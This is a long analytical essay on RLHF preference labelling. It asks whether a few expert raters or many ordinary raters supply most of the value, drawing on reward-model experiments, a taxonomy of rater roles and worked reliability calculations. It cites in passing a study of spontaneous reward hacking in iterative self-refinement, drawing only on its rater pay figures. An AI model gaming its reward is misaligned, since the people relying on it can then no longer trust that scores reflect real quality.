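The order changes again when the reward models are used to train a language model. NVIDIA started with a model that scored 62.4 percent on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Training with the reward model from the general, STEM and code pools raised the score to 87.0 percent, while the multilingual reward model raised it to only 69.8 percent, despite having done better on RM-Bench. The specialists may therefore have helped more than the RM-Bench results suggest, although most of the comparisons in the general, STEM and code mixture came from the general pool. The dataset also provides little evidence on some subjects where knowledge arguably matters most, because its guidelines required raters to skip requests for medical, legal and financial advice.

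Screening and checking raters probably reduces errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that software for detecting suspicious labels flagged 39.0 percent of those in HH-RLHF but only 3.6 percent in the original HelpSteer dataset, whose raters had to pass a training course and preliminary assignments. The two datasets differ in other ways, and a flagged label is not necessarily wrong. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who checked 100 HH-RLHF labels flagged by another method judged 47 to be mistakes. The HelpSteer raters were also trained and supervised, which a company can do with people who have no special knowledge of the subject.

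Other companies also pay for expertise. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that company staff with relevant professional expertise labelled 150,000 examples for a reward model, at their normal salaries. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, directly or through vendors, despite having the strongest language models, and infer that specialists' data remains valuable.

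These purchases show what laboratories believe, which may be wrong. The laboratories may have good private evidence, but they may also be copying their competitors or paying for extra caution in subjects where a mistake would be embarrassing. Specialists can also do other work, such as writing model answers and rubrics, so a company that hires them does not necessarily think they are much better than other raters at choosing between two responses.

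### Valuable comparisons and valuable raters

The main objection to the first argument is that the slice experiments find value concentrated in certain comparisons, whereas the Newton view requires it to be concentrated in certain people. Suppose a hundred raters give a hundred labels each, and 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Each rater may have made 20 mistakes, or 20 raters may have got every label wrong while the other 80 made no mistakes. Sorting the labels into slices could give the same result in both cases, but the developer could fix the dataset by dismissing raters only in the second. Even then, the value would come from 80 percent of the raters rather than from a few.

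Neither *Secrets of RLHF* nor Lin and colleagues sorted labels by rater. Some research on wrong labels also leaves the rater out of its assumptions. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), for example, models the chance of a wrong label as depending on the content of the comparison and the relation between the two responses. That is reasonable, since some pairs are harder for everybody, but it omits differences in skill between raters.

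Sorting labels this way could even work against experts. A label ranks low in *Secrets of RLHF* if reward models trained on everyone's labels score the rejected response higher. Careless mistakes rank low, but so would the label of an expert who noticed something most raters missed. If the Newton view is true, the lowest-ranked labels in a technical dataset might include some of its best. That was probably uncommon in HH-RLHF, where reversing the lowest-ranked labels helped.

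*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels only where they are most needed. Its results are not evidence about experts, though they are easily mistaken for it. The method uses the language model GPT-4o to label every comparison, then trains a reward model on those labels. GPT-4o's label is probably wrong where the reward model scores the two responses about equally, or scores the one GPT-4o rejected higher. The method sends a batch of these comparisons to people, gives their labels extra weight, trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

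On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6 percent of the comparisons raised accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. On a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, labels for 7 percent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 percent. Each human label on HH-RLHF improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen comparison. Language models trained on the resulting data did slightly better than those trained entirely on human labels.

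This experiment includes no data on individual raters. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from existing datasets, trained a reward model on them, and reversed the 20 to 25 percent that conflicted with the model's predictions. They then treated the revised labels as the truth, so every "human" label was correct by definition. Because a reward model helped set these labels, they may also be easier for another reward model to match. The results are good evidence that a developer can save money by choosing comparisons carefully, but they would be the same whether professors or crowdworkers had supplied the labels.

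They do suggest how someone who holds the Newton view could answer the objection. If a small number of hard comparisons provide most of the value that AI labels cannot supply, and only experts can judge those comparisons reliably, then a few experts could supply most of the value of human labelling. The second condition is doubtful because expertise doesn't help equally with all hard comparisons. Some are hard because the rater has to notice an error in a proof, and an expert will do better on those. Others are hard because the two responses are almost equally good. In one ambiguous pair from *Secrets of RLHF*, a user asks for help with a running routine and both responses just ask what kind the user wants, so a professional running coach would have little advantage in choosing between them.

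A developer who kept records of who gave each label could investigate directly whether a few raters supply most of the value. The influence functions that Min and colleagues used estimate how much a slight increase in one label's weight would raise or lower a reward model's error on a trusted set of comparisons. Adding up the estimates for each rater's labels would give a rough idea of who supplied the value. Min and colleagues used influence functions to compare an expert with a non-expert, but both raters were simulated.

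## The case that many ordinary raters supply the value

Ordinary raters could be less accurate than experts and still supply most of the value. As a group, they may cover a wider range of situations than a few experts could. When several of them judge the same pair, their votes also give some idea of how strongly people prefer one response, which is hard to learn from one person's choice. Some questions may also be for the public to decide, and on those an expert's label would count no more than anyone else's.

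### Where the variety comes from

A reward model has to score responses to whatever people type, from tax questions to half-finished poems. Its training comparisons cover only a small part of that range, so it has to score the rest by their similarity to those comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the scores of two texts are only meaningfully comparable if similar training comparisons connect them. A reward model trained only on poems therefore has little basis for scoring code, however good its poetry raters were.

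*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports a test of this on real data. The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and evaluated them all on test comparisons from one of the four. Accuracy depended partly on how far apart a model placed better and worse responses, and partly on how well its training data covered the kinds of comparison in the test. The result comes from only four datasets, but it suggests that well-judged comparisons are less useful if they don't cover what users ask about.

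Ordinary people may be the best source of that coverage. Chhabra and Iyengar found that less active users asked most of the questions on Stack Overflow. Raters closely resemble these users when they write the conversations as well as judge them, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose these crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. Anthropic did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. The resulting data was varied, but later researchers found many doubtful labels in it.

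The parallel fails when the raters don't write the prompts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the prompts in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from real users' conversations with chatbots. The users supplied the variety in those datasets, and hiring more raters would not have added any new prompts.

A small team can label a large and varied set of prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained with human labels from fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair. In an earlier experiment, the developers gained almost nothing from adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to their starting set, whereas adding curated ones steadily improved the results. The experiment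 shows that adding more data can fail to help, but not that ordinary raters' labels are worthless, since the 12 million were simply comparisons that nobody had checked.

Developers could also skip the raters and learn from users directly. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained on the feedback that people give in ordinary conversations with chatbots. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better than some with 70 billion, although differences between the starting models may explain part of this. A user who complains about an answer also wrote the request, and knows better than any rater what it meant. This result supports the Ortega hypothesis in general, but it is weaker support for the Ortega view of raters, because these users are not raters.

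### What several raters reveal about one pair

If a rater picks response A, the choice alone doesn't show whether A is slightly better or far better. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a stronger preference means that a larger share of people choose A, and one choice is very weak evidence of that share. Four choices give a rough estimate. If 70 percent of people prefer A, four randomly chosen raters will all pick it about 24 percent of the time, and they will split evenly or favour B about 35 percent of the time.

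Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method can use rough estimates like this. It ranks a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to put its score gaps in the same order. The method uses only the order, so the measure of strength doesn't have to be precise. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

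For MultiPref, the researchers calculated preference strength by averaging the four raters' votes. A clear preference counts as 1, a slight preference as 0.5 and a tie as 0, and votes for the other response are negative. If two raters clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the strength is (2 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. To imitate normal practice, the researchers chose one label at random to decide which response counted as better, and used all four only to calculate the strength.

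On RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose prompts come from outside MultiPref, reward models trained with ResponseRank averaged 55.6 percent over 30 runs, three points more than models trained the ordinary way. With 70 percent of the comparisons, ResponseRank did slightly better than ordinary training did with all of them.

Cheaper measures of strength did not work as well. Using raters' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, although a third of the comparisons had no partner to be ranked against. Using the time a rater took made the reward model worse. Having four votes was not enough in itself either, since using them directly as target probabilities in ordinary training changed the score by half a point or less.

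However, the saving of 30 percent is in pairs, and each pair needed four labels. Ordinary training on 100 pairs takes 100 labels, while ResponseRank on 70 pairs takes 280. The RewardBench 2 scores at different training sizes show how much this matters:

| Share of training pairs | Ordinary training, one label per pair | ResponseRank, four labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.2 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 40.8 | 41.2 |
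| 50% | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| 70% | 49.0 | 53.1 |
| 100% | 52.6 | 55.6 |

With 30 percent of the pairs, ResponseRank used about 20 percent more labels than ordinary training used on the full set, and scored 11.4 points lower. A developer who pays per label would therefore have done much better to buy single labels on new pairs. This may change with larger datasets, because ordinary training gained nothing from the last tenth of the pairs. Once new pairs stop helping, extra votes on the old ones may be a better use of the money.

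The ordinary-training column is also a crude removal test, because Kaufmann and colleagues made the smaller training sets by leaving out raters at random. Removing half of the comparisons this way lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 6.4 points. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, accuracy was about 71 percent with either a tenth of the data or all of it. Training for too long explains some of this lack of improvement, but even with a shorter run accuracy rose only from 71.8 to 74.2 percent. The additional raters mostly helped with unfamiliar material, as the breadth argument predicts. But adding raters also added new prompts and responses, which may be the real source of the improvement.

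These results don't show that ordinary raters would have been enough, since two of the four votes on every pair came from experts. The benchmark may also miss part of the votes' value. *RMGAP* (2026) argues that most current tests of reward models assume everyone has the same preferences. Such tests give a reward model little credit for reflecting disagreement among people.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) measures how closely reward models can match the raters' vote shares. If 70 percent of raters prefer response A to response B, a single reward model that only picks a winner can do no better than to pick A every time, which treats the share as 100 percent and gives a squared error of 0.09. A group of ten reward models has no error if seven of them pick A. In the paper's experiments, a handful of individually weaker reward models matched the votes better than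 any single model of this kind could. Developers need several raters' judgements of the same pair to train or check such a group, so one expert per pair would not be enough, however good the expert was.

### When a larger pool makes things worse

Hiring more raters can also harm a reward model. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots on crowdsourced judgements of which of two stretches of movement was better. They drew the same number of comparisons from each pool of 10, 25, 50 and 100 raters. They used each reward model to train a robot controller and scored the controller on its actual task.

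All the existing types of reward model the researchers tried did worse as the pool of raters grew. The strongest, a single transformer network, declined the most. The researchers' own design stayed nearly level. With 10 raters it scored about the same as the single network, but with 100 it led by 84.3 to 77.4 on the walking and running tasks. It has four components that score the movement separately, and it weights them according to the kind of movement. The paper calls these components experts, but they are parts of the network, not expert raters.

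Yuan and colleagues think that the raters used different criteria. One person may reward a steady gait and another forward progress, and a single network can only learn a compromise between them. This is plausible, but their design doesn't fully solve the problem. Its weights depend on the movement, not the rater, so each movement still gets one score even when two people disagree about the same pair. The design was also less affected by random errors, so it may just be better at handling noise of any kind. Reversing an extra 10 percent of the labels lowered its performance by about 3.4 points, compared with 6.8 for the single network.

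This result is a problem for the Ortega view but doesn't help the Newton view much. The researchers did not choose the ten raters for skill, so the result favours a small, consistent group over a large, mixed one, regardless of who is in it. Robots are also an unusually favourable case for small groups, because the task has a score that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. If ten people with similar tastes train a chatbot, the training leaves out everyone else's tastes, and a test like this one would not detect the omission.

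The results on MultiPref and on robots are compatible because the methods used different information. ResponseRank used a record of how much the raters agreed on each pair. The ordinary reward models in the robot experiment learned from a mixture of labels without that record, so they could not distinguish pairs on which raters disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. Large-scale datasets typically contain one label per comparison, so most developers' data is closer to that of the robot experiment.

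### What raters are for

So far, both sides have assumed that a label is an attempt to get something right. Coyne argues that raters can play three roles, which developers rarely distinguish.

Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so a designer has no reason to keep a label they disagree with. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

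Under the evidence model, raters give designers evidence about facts, such as whether a claim is true, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work under this model because Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

In the authority model, raters represent the public, much as a small legislature would. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act on it, even if the designers think it is mistaken. To have this authority, the raters would have to be a random or representative sample, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by their decisions. Coyne doesn't claim that an individual crowdworker has it.

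A comparison in MultiPref shows how much depends on the raters' role. A user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other listed some methods. Suppose a developer asks 100 people which response is less harmful, and 65 choose the refusal and 35 choose the list. Five of the 100 are vets, and four of them choose the list because they think its methods are harmless and that an owner who gets no guidance may do something worse. The developer's policy is never to give advice on punishing animals.

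Under the extension model, the refusal is the right answer because it follows the company's policy. The 35 people who chose the list, including the four vets, made a mistake. An expert is someone who knows the policy well, and a label is valuable if it matches what the designers would have chosen. If all 100 people had chosen the list, the designers could have overruled them.

If the labels are evidence about whether animals will get hurt, the vets are the experts, and their four-to-one vote may outweigh the majority. A label is then valuable if the person who gave it knows about animals, and the developer would have done better to ask more vets and fewer members of the public.

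If the labels are evidence about public opinion, the public is divided 65 to 35, and the vets count as five people among a hundred. An expert on public opinion would be someone who can predict what others think, but asking a representative sample is simpler. The value of a label then depends on who else is in the sample, so the first label from a group not yet sampled is worth more than the fiftieth from a group already well covered.

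Under the authority model, the refusal wins if the agreed rule is a majority vote. The vets may try to persuade the others, but their knowledge doesn't give them extra votes. No one is an expert rater in the usual sense, and each label is worth the same because each person has the same right to a say.

The Newton view depends on some raters being more reliable than others. That makes sense under the extension and evidence models, although the most reliable raters will differ between the two. It makes little sense under the authority model, where the vote itself determines the right answer, so experts have no independent answer to judge more accurately than other raters.

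This is probably the best argument for ordinary raters, but it supports fewer current arrangements than it might seem to. Crowdworkers are ordinary people but not a representative sample of the public. HelpSteer2's raters, for example, all lived in the United States. Developers also rarely agree to be bound by what raters decide. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its raters' independence while keeping most of the control, and so appear to shift its own responsibility for harm onto them.

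Representing the public also doesn't require a very large workforce. When the public is evenly split on a question, a random sample of 1,000 people can usually estimate the split to within about three percentage points. The authority model is an argument for choosing raters carefully, and a few hundred well-chosen people might have a better claim to represent the public than 10,000 who happened to sign up.

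### How much disagreement is error?

The authority model and the use of labels as evidence of public opinion would matter little if raters disagreed only because some were careless. Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree, using the individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a comparison as divided if raters preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this standard, 39 percent of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were divided. The usual version of HelpSteer2 leaves out comparisons with high disagreement.

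The researchers read 100 divided comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, several of which could apply to the same comparison. The most common was length, which played a part in 38 percent of the divided comparisons in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20 and 32 percent, and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation in 20 and 22 percent. For example, when one user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt, and neither is clearly wrong. Mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, played a part in only 14 percent of the divided comparisons in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

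Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects real differences between people. That seems broadly right, especially for length and taste, but the percentages are less certain than they look. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the comparisons. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a reader can usually attribute a disagreement to one of those differences even when the real cause was inattention. When three of the researchers classified the same examples, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

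Standard reward models don't detect these divisions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models' score gaps were smaller for comparisons that strongly divided raters. Standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when they were trained on every rater's label. A reward model that predicts both an average score and how much people will vary around it scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual choices about as accurately as the standard models. So the labels contain some information about disagreement that ordinary training doesn't capture, but it's hard to extract.

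A developer who ignores disagreement among raters still ends up taking a side, without a vote by raters or a recommendation from experts. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge comparisons on which raters disagreed and in which one response complied with a request and the other refused. The model chose the compliant response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

### Facts and votes

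Even if everyone should have an equal say about politics or offensiveness, it doesn't follow that everyone should have an equal say about medicine, because raters' preferences don't determine whether a drug dose is safe. Of 100 randomly chosen people, 90 could prefer a response with the wrong dose, perhaps because it is friendlier.

Coyne accepts this and recommends choosing the raters' role to fit the question. A question about a drug dose requires evidence from people with the relevant knowledge, while a question about whether a word is offensive requires evidence of what the community thinks. Representatives of the public should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on a political controversy, but the designers can largely decide its tone themselves. Developers would therefore collect separate labels for separate aspects of a response, each with its own raters, instructions and way of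 combining votes. Even "helpfulness" may need splitting, because it includes both correctness and length.

MultiPref already collects separate judgements of this kind, so the approach is practical, although the same four people give all of them. It is less clear whether raters can keep the aspects apart. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on HelpSteer2 in which people's ratings of a response's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their ratings of its overall quality. Perhaps correctness decides what people think of a response, or perhaps people who like a response tend to assume it is correct. In the second case, asking them a separate question about facts won't produce an independent answer. Giving the factual question to different people who know the subject would reduce this problem.

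Someone also has to combine the aspects, since a reward model used for training normally produces a single score. Coyne leaves open how to do this, and points out that raters who give ordinary overall labels already weigh the aspects against each other without saying how. Suppose pharmacists find that one response gives a slightly wrong dose, and a representative sample of the public finds the other response insulting. Both groups may be right, but the developer still has to decide which response gets the higher score.

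## How much better a rater must be for a minority to dominate

On factual questions such as drug doses, some raters can be right more often than others. We can partly calculate how much more often a few raters would have to be right to supply most of the value.

The calculations here assume that every comparison has one right answer, that each rater chooses it with a fixed probability p (the rater's reliability), and that errors are independent, so one rater's mistake on a comparison doesn't make another rater's mistake on it more likely. The main example uses illustrative reliabilities of 0.90 for an expert and 0.65 for ordinary raters.

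### Several raters on one comparison

Suppose an expert prefers response A and several ordinary raters prefer B. Nitzan and Paroush worked out in 1982 that the best way to decide between them is a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013, *Consistency of weighted majority votes*). The expert's odds are 9 to 1, so her weight is 2.20. An ordinary rater's odds are about 1.86 to 1, for a weight of 0.62. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero.

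The expert outweighs the others if her weight exceeds the sum of theirs, or equivalently if her odds exceed the product of theirs. Three dissenting raters have combined odds of 6.4, so A is still the better bet, but with a probability of only 58 percent. Four have combined odds of 11.9, so B becomes the better bet.

A developer who doesn't know which rater is the expert might take a simple majority vote instead. The majority needs 17 raters with a reliability of 0.65 to be right as often as the expert, or seven with a reliability of 0.73.

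Weighting raters requires estimating each one's reliability, and short tests do this poorly. Suppose a developer gives ten experts and ninety ordinary raters five questions with known answers. About six experts will get all five right, but so will about ten ordinary raters, by luck. The formula would give all sixteen an infinite weight. With twenty questions and a pass mark of 17, about nine experts and four ordinary raters would pass. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight for short tests, the share of correct answers minus one half. It avoids infinite weights, but they point out that it cannot take advantage of a single highly competent expert as the best rule does. Even with perfect estimates, this weight would let an expert in this example outweigh only two dissenting ordinary raters.

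Developers can also estimate reliability without a test, from how raters disagree. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, guess the right answers from the votes, score each rater against those guesses, use the scores to improve the guesses, and repeat. They then give more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, tested a different method of this kind on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most with error rates between 15 and 40 percent. It usually beat a simple majority vote, especially when the raters' error rates differed widely, since weighting gains little when raters are about equally good.

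### One rater per comparison

Most large datasets have only one label per comparison, so there are no votes to weight. A label's value then depends on how much it helps the reward model learn the difference between the two responses' scores.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, add rater errors to the Bradley-Terry formula. Let d be A's score minus B's score, so that σ(d) is the probability that A is the right answer, given what the reward model can tell about the pair. A rater with reliability p then chooses A with probability

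pσ(d) + (1 − p)σ(−d) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)σ(d)

The factor 2p − 1 measures how much better the rater is than someone who guesses. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0.8 for the expert, 0.3 for an ordinary rater and 0 for someone who guesses. An ordinary rater's choices therefore respond to a change in d only 0.3 times as strongly as error-free choices would.

Statisticians measure how much one observation reveals about an unknown number by its Fisher information. For a label, this is the square of the rate at which the probability of choosing A changes with d, divided by the label's variance. When the responses are closely matched, σ(d) is close to one half, its slope is 1/4 and the label's variance is also 1/4. The information in one label is therefore ((2p − 1)/4)² / (1/4), or (2p − 1)²/4. An error-free label provides 1/4. Dividing the first by the second gives

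value per label = (2p − 1)²

An expert's label is worth 0.64 of an error-free one and an ordinary rater's only 0.09, so one expert label is worth about seven ordinary ones. The gap is this large because a label's worth is proportional to the square of its signal strength. An ordinary rater's signal is 0.3 times as strong as an error-free one, so it takes about 11 times as many labels to stand out equally well from the noise.

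*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) uses the average of the same quantity, (2p − 1)², to measure a crowd's "collective quality". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for wrong labels that divides the training loss by a related factor, one minus twice the error rate, or 2p − 1. If the error rate is one half, the labels are guesses and there is nothing to learn from them, so the correction would divide by zero.

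For pairs that are not closely matched, all labels are worth less, but the expert's relative advantage is larger. Her label is worth about nine ordinary ones at a score gap of 1.5 and about fourteen at a gap of 3.

Seven ordinary labels can replace an expert's label only if they are on seven different comparisons. On a single comparison, the majority of seven ordinary raters is right 80 percent of the time, which makes the majority label worth 0.36, while seven labels on separate comparisons are worth 0.63 in total. This is why it took 17 raters to match the expert on one comparison. It also fits the results from MultiPref, where, for a fixed number of labels, labeling new pairs once worked better than adding votes to old pairs.

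### A pool of 100 raters

Suppose 100 raters do equal amounts of work on different comparisons. Ten are experts with a reliability of 0.90, and the other ninety have a reliability of 0.65. If one unit is the value of an error-free rater's work, the experts supply 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 units and the others supply 90 × 0.09 = 8.1. The experts are a tenth of the pool and supply 44 percent of the value.

That total of 14.5 units assumes that the developer gives each label its ideal weight, which for closely matched responses is proportional to the rater's edge. If all labels count equally, the pool behaves like 100 raters with the average edge, which is 0.35, and supplies 100 × 0.35² = 12.25 units. So a developer who knew every rater's reliability would gain about 18 percent from using it. The results depend heavily on how good the ordinary raters are:

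| Reliability of the other ninety | Experts' share of the value | Experts alone | Everyone, unweighted | Everyone, ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 88% | 6.4 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.60 | 64% | 6.4 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.65 | 44% | 6.4 | 12.25 | 14.5 |
| 0.70 | 31% | 6.4 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| 0.80 | 16% | 6.4 | 38.4 | 38.8 |

The experts supply half of the value only if the others' reliability falls to about 0.63. Raising the experts' reliability has much less effect. Even if they never made a mistake, they would supply only 55 percent of the value alongside ninety raters with a reliability of 0.65.

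If all raters do equal work, the top tenth supply most of the value when their edge over guessing is more than three times everyone else's. The top fifth need more than twice the edge of the others, and the top 1 percent need nearly ten times. An edge can't exceed 1, so the top 1 percent can dominate only if the other 99 percent have a reliability below about 0.55, which is close to guessing. A tenth of the raters could therefore plausibly dominate on hard questions, but a handful of top raters in a large pool could not. Unequal workloads can change this. If each expert in the original pool did twice as much work as each of the other raters, the experts' share of the value would rise from 44 to 61 percent.

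The strong Newton claim is that a developer could discard the other ninety raters without loss. Under these assumptions, that is never true with ideal weights, because even a poor label adds a little information. If every label counts equally, the experts alone do better than the full pool when the others' reliability is below about 0.60.

Adding a few ordinary raters to a team of experts can also lower the total. If a developer adds seven raters at 0.65 to the ten experts and counts all labels equally, the total falls from 6.4 to 6.0 units. It takes 18 ordinary raters to bring it back above 6.4. A developer who tests only five or ten ordinary raters alongside the experts could therefore conclude that ordinary raters are useless, even though adding ninety would nearly double the total.

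### Shared errors and harmful raters

Of the assumptions in these calculations, the one that most favors ordinary raters is that their errors are independent. Berend and Kontorovich call it the only truly restrictive assumption behind the weighting rule. Suppose that on a fifth of comparisons the longer response is wrong but attractive, and ordinary raters choose correctly only 20 percent of the time. On the rest they are right about 76 percent of the time, so their overall reliability is still 0.65. A majority of 17 would be right 90 percent of the time if errors were independent, but in this case it is right only 79 percent of the time, because it is almost always wrong on the misleading fifth. Adding more raters can't raise this above 80 percent, so no number of ordinary raters can match the expert.

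A reward model trained on such labels would have the same problem, because each additional label would reinforce its tendency to score longer responses higher. Expertise prevents this only if experts don't share the bias, and the software engineers in NVIDIA's code pool appear to have shared a bias.

Methods that estimate reliability from disagreement could make shared errors worse. If most raters are biased toward longer responses, these methods will often treat the longer response as correct and an expert who resists the bias as unreliable. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) reports that the plain Bradley-Terry model performs badly when raters vary in reliability, and that a well-known extension with a separate reliability for each rater cannot extract any information from biased answers.

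A rater with a reliability below 0.5 is worse than one who guesses. Suppose ten of the ninety ordinary raters misread the instructions and have a reliability of 0.40. If every rater's labels count equally, the pool's total falls from 12.25 to 9.0 units. Deleting those ten raters' labels raises it to 11.4.

In principle, a developer could do better still by reversing the ten raters' labels, since people who are reliably wrong are informative. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train a reward model along with a trust value for each rater, which becomes negative if the rater's labels consistently contradict the reward model. Reversing all the scores and all the trust values would fit the labels equally well, so the method needs a majority of reliable raters to determine which version is right. In synthetic tests with such a majority, it chose the right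 version about 99 percent of the time. The raters were simulated, and the later tests trained simulated robots, so this shows only that the idea can work.

A rater who is only slightly better than guessing can lower the total if all labels count equally. A new rater needs an edge of at least about half the pool's average to help an unweighted pool, which in the example means a reliability of about 0.59. Screening out the weakest raters can therefore be worthwhile even if a few experts don't supply most of the value.

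### Value per dollar

An expert with a reliability of 0.90 is a better buy than an ordinary rater with a reliability of 0.65 if her labels cost less than about 7.1 times as much. If the ordinary rater's reliability is 0.73, the limit drops to about three times. Prices may vary less between projects than these limits do, so a developer probably needs to know the ordinary raters' reliability before comparing quotes.

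*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) paid $25 an hour to 23 raters from the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities, and they did a trial round first. They graded essays rather than comparing responses, but if a comparison took six minutes, a label at that rate would cost $2.50. If these raters had a reliability of 0.90, they would be the better buy unless ordinary labels, with a reliability of 0.65, cost less than about 35 cents each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimated its costs at 10 to 70 cents per pair, a range that includes that threshold, so either kind of rater could be the better buy.

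A group of raters can supply more value per dollar than the others without supplying most of the total value. Suppose each expert in the pool of 100 costs five times as much as an ordinary rater. The ten experts cost as much as fifty ordinary raters and supply 0.128 units per ordinary wage, while the other ninety raters supply 0.09. A developer would get more value by spending the next dollar on an expert, even though the experts supply only 44 percent of the current total.

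The limit of 7.1 applies when the developer can always find new comparisons for ordinary raters to label. In a subject with few prompts, the developer may have to collect several votes on each comparison instead. Matching one expert label then takes 17 ordinary labels, so an expert label is worth up to 17 times the price of an ordinary one.

### Experiments on quality and quantity

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) varied the quality and number of labels as part of more than 12,000 training runs. They simulated raters by taking an existing reward model's scores as the truth and making errors more likely when two scores were close. With 40,000 labels, they tried error rates from 5 to 38 percent. Separately, they held rater skill constant and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. They tested each reward model by having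 it choose the best of 500 responses.

Reward models performed worse as the share of wrong labels rose, but the size of the drop depended on the training method. Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry training with ordinary classifiers, which learn from each response separately whether it tends to win. Bradley-Terry training was better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased, and it improved more consistently with extra labels. A developer with unreliable raters may therefore recover some of the lost performance by changing the training method.

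The main results vary quality or quantity but not both, so they don't show how many ordinary labels replace an expert's. The simulated raters also made most of their mistakes on close pairs, which differs from the formula's assumptions but is probably more realistic. Pan and colleagues also say that errors in preference data typically depend on the comparison, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

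A rater's reliability therefore depends partly on how difficult the pairs are. Sun and colleagues calculate that a simulated rater who labels 67 percent of pairs correctly would label 84 percent correctly if the quality of the responses varied about three times as much. A company could make its raters look much more reliable by giving them easier pairs.

The formula also measures information, which isn't the same as performance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models after replacing some of the labels with random ones. Replacing half gives a reliability of roughly 0.75, which by the formula removes about three-quarters of the information. Yet average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench fell only from 0.843 to 0.757, compared with 0.532 when all the labels were random. The reward model therefore lost only 28 percent of the accuracy it had gained from training, presumably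 because it had more labels than it needed to get the easier pairs right. Accuracy held up well on safety questions but fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions, where reliable raters therefore seem to matter most.

In the newest experiments, the returns to more comparisons diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. They used the larger model to measure how much each trained model's top-ranked response improved on an average response. The best improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On such a curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons brings half of the improvement that going from 600 to 300,000 does.

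Aouad and colleagues then added noise to the labels, so that 33.6 percent differed from the originals. The same type of curve still fitted well, though slightly less closely, and they suspect that the noise takes more labels to average out.

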